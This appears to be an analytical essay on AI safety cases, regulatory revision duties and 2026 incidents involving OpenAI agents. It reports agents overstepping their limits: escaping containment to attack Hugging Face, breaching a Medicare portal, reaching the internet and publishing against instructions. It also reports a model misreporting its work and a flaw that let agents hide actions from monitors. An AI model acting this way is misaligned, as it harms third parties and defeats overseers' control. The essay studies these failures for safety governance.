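People with different knowledge and better access are more likely to find something outside that shared list. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would give four outside organisations access to internal models, training data, monitoring systems and staff. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI hopes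 that such work will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The arrangement was new and had not yet produced results.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) formally commits developers who sign it to some of this continual search. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Developers who sign send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model that could cause harm on a very large scale, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

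The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined that explanation. Examples in the Code include further training, new tools, more computation per task, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. The hacking tool in the cyber example would clearly qualify. The Code also expects developers to monitor models after release, for example through user feedback and anonymous reports, and to give outside evaluators access.

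A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete any necessary new assessment before putting the change on the market. If the reason for an update comes from outside, such as a tool built by someone else, the developer has a reasonable time to complete the update, and the Code doesn't automatically require the model to be withdrawn meanwhile. If the developer finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must act, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer makes the first judgement in each case, and the AI Office supervises.

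### OpenAI's six-month check

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a version of these duties. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also records why it accepts a model's risks and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are much like triggers, but they can't include problems that nobody could reasonably foresee.

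For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses or connections within OpenAI's own systems, and serious incidents. They don't include an outsider's tool, although that would fit the general rule. OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

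Whatever happens in between, OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the rules in the EU Code.

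The first exception creates a problem for an inability argument, because a developer may need a new evaluation to discover whether a model's capabilities have changed. A change in context can also make a model more dangerous even if its capabilities stay the same. The general duty to update the report would still apply to such a change, but somebody would have to notice the change before they could update the report.

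The second exception could apply often. OpenAI's leading models have recently come out about 57 days apart. A company with that schedule would be less than a month from its next release roughly half the time. It would also release about three newer models before any one model's first six-month check. By then the older model might no longer be among the company's most capable, so the scheduled check might not cover it even if millions of people still used it.

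Monitoring matters even more for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI thinks monitoring and other measures around the model address many of these risks better than tests before release do, and it describes its approach as exploratory. Much of the evidence about manipulation will be available only once people are using the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but it doesn't require people to stop using a released model while OpenAI reassesses it. The company's older policy for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, is clearer about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. All three are part of OpenAI, which benefits from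 keeping the model available.

### Safety cases during training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. At the time, OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

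The guidelines give people inside the company more power to stop a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders should review the safety case, each with a veto. The leaders in charge of a run should also be accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

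Some of the proposals would also help reviewers find the effects of a new doubt. Developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or scoring other models' answers. Otherwise, a fault in one model could pass into its successors, whose own safety cases might not mention it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. But the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not deployment within the company or to the public.

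OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, so the safety case for the next one should include the doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra until somebody shows that further training has dealt with them.

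OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the approach from research to internal use and then to public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI may take these decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee provides oversight. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containing the model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring once employees can connect the model to company systems and the wider internet. The safety argument for the same model therefore has to change at each stage.

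### Fixed dates, events and the power to stop

Under its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), Anthropic also reassesses the dangers from its models on a schedule, normally publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports can account for changes that no trigger covered, but a new hacking tool might appear the day after one comes out. The rewrite removed Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

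| Commitment | What prompts a review or revision | Who decides | Must use stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Material doubt about why the risks are acceptable; also a six-month schedule for the most capable models | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Not automatically; a deliberate change must wait for its assessment |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Material doubt; also a six-month check with exceptions | OpenAI | No such rule |
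| OpenAI's training guidelines | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Senior leaders, each with a veto | A run should pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert; deployment is outside the guidelines |
| OpenAI's staged review | Moving a model to its next stage | OpenAI, with oversight from a board committee | The model cannot advance until it passes |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A regular schedule | Anthropic | Not automatically |

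The strictest rules apply before a release, when a developer can delay a model without taking it away from anyone. In the cyber example, the model has been public for four months when the new tool raises its score to 36. Under the EU Code or OpenAI's governance framework, the developer would have to reassess the model, but people could keep using it with the tool until the developer decided the risk was unacceptable.

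## Whether continual revision can replace completeness

A developer that corrects its safety case after release exposes people to each fault until somebody finds and fixes it. For many faults this exposure is reasonable, because the alternative is to claim that the safety case is complete, which nobody can support.

The developer of a public chatbot can honestly state, for example, that on 1 March it knew of twelve doubts about a particular version, had dealt with ten, accepted the other two, and would withdraw the model under specified conditions. A hospital or regulator can check this statement, see when it expires and learn what to watch for. That makes it more useful than a claim to have found every doubt, which no developer can honestly make.

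If the safety case only has to hold until the next review, the developer also doesn't have to show that the model will be safe for years. A doubt that would rule out that claim may be tolerable for a month with a thousand users. The search for doubts still has to be complete enough to support a decision, but a wrong decision does less harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes revision working in this way. During limited internal use, people found that a model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions in ways that the company's planned tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new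 safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. However, the replays were few, and OpenAI assessed the results itself.

Correction can make up for an incomplete search only if somebody notices the failure and the first failure is tolerable. The developer must also be able to withdraw the system, and somebody must be willing to do it.

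### Harm before correction

Let *r* be the average harm that a fault does per day, *t*₁ the number of days until somebody notices it, and *t*₂ the further days until the developer stops it. The expected harm before correction is then

*H* = *r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

If an update makes a chatbot give 2,000 people a day the wrong opening hours for a shop, and each wasted trip costs $10, the harm is $20,000 a day. If the developer notices after three days and restores the old version a day later, the total is $80,000. Revision suits faults like this one, because halving the delay would halve the harm, and finding the fault before release might well have cost more.

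It is much less suited to a fault that does nothing until it causes a catastrophe. Suppose that such a fault causes λ catastrophes a month on average, each with a loss of *L*. The average harm is λ*L* a month. If the catastrophe is the first sign of trouble, the average wait before anyone notices is 1/λ months, and the expected harm by then is

λ*L* × 1/λ = *L*.

However rare a fault is, the developer learns of it only after one full catastrophe. A rarer fault just takes longer to cause one. The developer may retire the model before that happens, but then luck rather than revision has prevented the disaster.

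Lesser incidents can give a warning. Suppose that there are *k* of them for every catastrophe, that they occur at random times, and that people notice a share *d* of them and fix the fault at once. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the first warning anyone notices is

1/(1 + *kd*).

If lesser incidents are ten times as common as catastrophes and people notice half of them, the chance that a catastrophe happens before anyone notices a lesser incident is about 17 per cent. If people notice only one in ten, the chance is 50 per cent. Both figures assume that people understand a warning as soon as they see it.

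### What OpenAI noticed in 2026

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much the delay can vary.

| Incident | Began | When OpenAI recognised it | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, up to 55 days later | Emailed the Australian agency at least 29 days later |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, 9 days later | Told Hugging Face the same day |
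| Internet access during training | 20 September | After about 15 minutes | Stopped the run about two and a half hours later |

The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI responded by asking Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face about login details found in a separate investigation.

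OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several warnings the company had received by then. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a shared service failed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents got out another way the next day.

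OpenAI was already revising its defences and closed a known gap within two days, but it did not reconsider whether it could contain such capable agents at all. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The monitoring had worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, so the delay came mostly from people misjudging what they saw.

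Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed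 the breach.

The agent's access was brief, but anyone else who found the vulnerability could still have exploited it. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the only organisation that could fix it. In the model, this delay is part of *t*₂, and better monitoring would not have shortened it.

Both failures were tolerable. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The impact seems to have been minor more because of what the portal contained than because of any limit on the agent. A delay of nearly three months would have been much more serious if the files had held medical histories.

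### Failures that come before release

Neither failure came from a product in public use. OpenAI said on 21 July that the Hugging Face attack arose during an internal test of cyber skills, for which the company had reduced the models' usual safeguards. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agent in the Medicare case was also internal and lacked the safeguards of public models.

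A search for doubts that began at release would therefore have started too late for both. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity against Hugging Face as unsafe. If so, its customers were using systems with stronger safeguards than its own testers were. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the danger of a model taking unauthorised action applies to internal development as well as to release.

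The improvements that followed the long-running model's misbehaviour did not help either. OpenAI published its account of these improvements on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It had built the new safeguards for internal use of the model and had not switched them on in the cyber evaluation, which was meant to measure what the models could do without them. Reviewers had corrected one argument, but a similar weakness remained in a setting it did not cover.

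*Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns against dividing a safety case into separate cases for each stage of development, because decisions at one stage affect the next. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, had trained during the weeks when earlier gaps let agents exchange messages and reach the internet, so they may have learned habits in training that helped them during testing. Reviewers who looked only at the testing environment would have had no reason to ask about their training.

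### Hosted models and released weights

Buhl and colleagues treat deployment as a matter of degree. A developer can host a model on its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. If it hosts the model, it can restrict it, replace it or switch it off for everyone. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

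Published weights are different because nobody can recall them once they are out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason when he postponed the release of an open model for further safety tests in July 2025, according to the Greek news site Liberal.

Suppose that a fault lets criminals do $1 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and corrects the fault after ten days, the damage is about $330,000. If criminals have their own copies, no correction reaches them. Even if the damage halves every year as potential victims improve their defences, the total is

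$1 million × 12 / ln 2 ≈ $17 million,

or about 50 times as much. The developer can still revise the safety case, and the revision may help other people defend themselves, but it does nothing to the copies. A developer that publishes weights therefore needs an argument that covers the whole period in which the copies remain useful, including all the improvements that other people might make to them.

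Withdrawing a hosted model has limits too, because it doesn't undo what the model has already done. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running model published a training method on a public website, although its instructions were to post the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries on the same benchmark cited it. The disclosure did no obvious harm, but if the model had published somebody's medical records, closing the submission would not have made them private again.

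Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. A hospital that relies on a model to write its discharge letters needs another way to write them as soon as the developer switches the model off. If the hospital doesn't have one, the developer may hesitate to withdraw the model.

### Willingness to stop

OpenAI repeatedly paused parts of its work in 2026. Its article *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the article appeared in August. OpenAI also suspended much of its research computing after the Hugging Face attack and restored it one workload at a time. It reports great costs and delays from meeting its new security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests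 that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

In September, OpenAI dropped its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the trade-off in this case is that a model that gives up too easily on a hard task is less useful, but a more persistent one is more likely to go beyond what its user has authorised.

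This is real evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop. But it stopped research, training and a launch that had not yet happened, so no paying customers lost a public model. When it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it had an earlier version to offer instead. The harder test would be withdrawing a profitable model that has no substitute and a fault most customers never notice.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it restarted training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. A harder way may still exist.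 Like an inability argument, the decision to resume rested partly on a search that had found nothing sufficiently bad.

Commercial pressure can make such decisions harder, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers to one that continues. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public when they took different positions on pausing. In August, Anthropic maintained that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in its report were followed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it makes the first judgement of what is sufficient.

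Ryan Greenblatt, who led the experiments with password-locked models, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. He doubted that they could solve their security and scheming problems in time, or that a company without such a safety case would slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's pauses count against his doubt about voluntary slowing. But OpenAI stopped for only weeks at a time and resumed without a high-assurance safety case, so Greenblatt's main forecast still looks plausible. If he is right, developers will be revising weak safety cases, and frequent revision will not necessarily make them strong.

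### Repairing the argument instead of the system

Changing a document is usually easier than changing a model. In the cyber example, the developer could respond to the new score of 36 out of 100 by raising the danger threshold from 40 per cent to 50. This would bring the safety case up to date without making the model any less dangerous.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Developers revising their own safety cases may be especially prone to this, because they have already defended the conclusion. The alert of 27 June may be an example. Responders attributed the strange activity to a known evaluation, and staff let the evaluation continue, even though knowing the source did not make the activity harmless. OpenAI's account does not explain why the evaluation was allowed to continue,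 so confirmation bias is only one possible cause.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. Greenblatt is similarly concerned that writing a safety case leads researchers to argue for a model's safety when they should be collecting evidence about its risks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development onwards. They are right about what a safety case should be, but a better definition does not remove Greenblatt's concern, which is about what people do when they write one.

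Changing only the argument is sometimes correct. If reviewers find that a test was invalid, then rerun it correctly and get the same result, the system needs no repair. A workable rule would let a developer keep its conclusion only if it has new evidence or has changed the system. If it changes only the wording, it would have to weaken the claim. The developer in the cyber example could limit its safety claim to vetted users, but it would then have to remove everyone else's access.

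### Who pays for discovery

Finding doubts about OpenAI's models involved organisations that had not volunteered to help. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, yet its staff had to detect the attack and clean up after it. Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

When other people bear most of the harm, a developer has too little reason to stop. Suppose that it pays for a share *s* of the daily harm *r*, and that withdrawing the model would cost it *c* a day. On financial grounds alone, it stops only if

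*sr* > *c*.

If the model does $20 million of harm a day and the developer has to pay for a tenth of it, keeping the model in use costs the developer $2 million a day. If withdrawing it would cost the developer $5 million a day, the developer saves money by keeping it in use, although the public loses four times as much as withdrawal would cost. A developer also cares about its reputation and may care about the people it harms, so the formula does not predict what it will do. But the formula shows why liability and a regulator with the power to order a withdrawal would matter.

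Defenders of continual revision can fairly answer that every industry learns partly from accidents, and that the public also benefits from AI. But the people whose systems a chatbot's agents break into are often not the people who use it for free, and an industry that learns from accidents has to tell the victims promptly. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 12 August, the agency would have had 29 more days to close the vulnerability. Australia also caused part of the delay, as its prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

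### What researchers expect of safety cases

There is little systematic evidence about expert opinion. One informal survey of researchers who work on AI safety cases quotes email replies from only two people: Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper with sixteen example arguments, and an anonymous expert. The other views in it come from published work. The survey does not record how many people received the questions, so it shows a range of opinion but not how common each view is. None of its questions was directly about whether revision can replace completeness.

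The anonymous expert expected safety cases to have a strong, positive influence, but wanted developers to state how confident they are in their claims and admitted that this confidence is hard to determine. Clymer thought most of the benefit would come from clearer thinking among researchers. He gave the example of rare faults that testing misses, which he considered hard to rule out even by examining a model's internal workings. Greenblatt expected only small effects on companies' behaviour, especially at less responsible ones.

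Clymer and Greenblatt both preferred risk reports in the near term. In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers it has observed without having to argue that the system is safe, so it would be less tempted to defend a conclusion. Risk reports also suit continual revision, because a developer can add a danger before finding an answer to it. But because a risk report never has to reach a conclusion, it doesn't give anyone a clear reason to withdraw the model.

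Clymer did not expect developers to give high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years, but he thought they might become more than 90 per cent confident in a superintelligent system by building a chain of trust. People would trust one AI system to help make the next one safe, and repeat this with each new system. Each link would have to be very reliable. If there were ten links and each independently had a 99 per cent probability of holding, the chain would have about a 90 per cent probability of holding. A developer might also have no chance to revise the argument after a link failed.

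### Reducing the cost of being wrong

Staged release reduces *r*, the harm per day, by limiting how many people use a model at first. Suppose that a fault gives one harmful answer a day for every 10,000 users, that about 50 people have to receive one before the developer hears of the problem, and that the developer then needs two days to act. With ten million users, there are 1,000 harmful answers a day. The developer hears of the fault within about an hour, and the total is

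50 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,050.

With 100,000 users, there are only ten a day, and the total is

50 + 2 × 10 = 70.

The number of harmful answers before anyone notices the fault is the same in both cases. Staged release prevents almost all the harmful answers that would otherwise occur during the two days the developer takes to act. It also slows discovery, because the smaller group takes five days to reveal the fault. A developer that opened the model to everyone after three days would not have found the fault during the first stage.

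The method works less well for catastrophes, because the first users may not include anyone who wants to cause one. Restrictions can help by withholding the most dangerous abilities. But OpenAI warns in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards on the broadly available version may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even if it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

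A narrower claim is easier to support, whether it covers fewer uses or a shorter time. However, a series of short claims can add up to a long exposure. If a developer accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster every month and renews the claim twelve times, the chance over the year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. Frequent renewal makes people safer only if each review has a real chance of finding a problem and leads to action when it does.

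Preset stopping rules shorten *t*₂ and make it harder to explain a warning away. On 27 June, OpenAI's evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

Such a rule will often stop work for nothing, and it should. If a pause costs $1 million, a breach costs $100 million and only 2 per cent of alerts are real, ignoring an alert costs

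0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

on average. Pausing is worthwhile every time, even though 49 pauses out of 50 will turn out to have been unnecessary. Staff who waited until they believed an alert would let most real breaches continue. But a long run of false alarms also creates pressure to relax the rule, so the developer has to keep improving the monitors as well.

In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. The delay was still far shorter than the nine days in July. Faster monitors would now bring little improvement, because staff took about ten times as long to stop the run as the monitors took to detect the problem.

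Outside reviewers have less reason to defend the original conclusion, but they need to be able to choose where to look. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins after the warnings of May, 27 June and 5 July, and ends a week before OpenAI traced the attack. The assignment therefore covered how the agents behaved but left out most of the evidence about why OpenAI was slow to respond.

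In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its public products. They had not verified the patches when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) in October.
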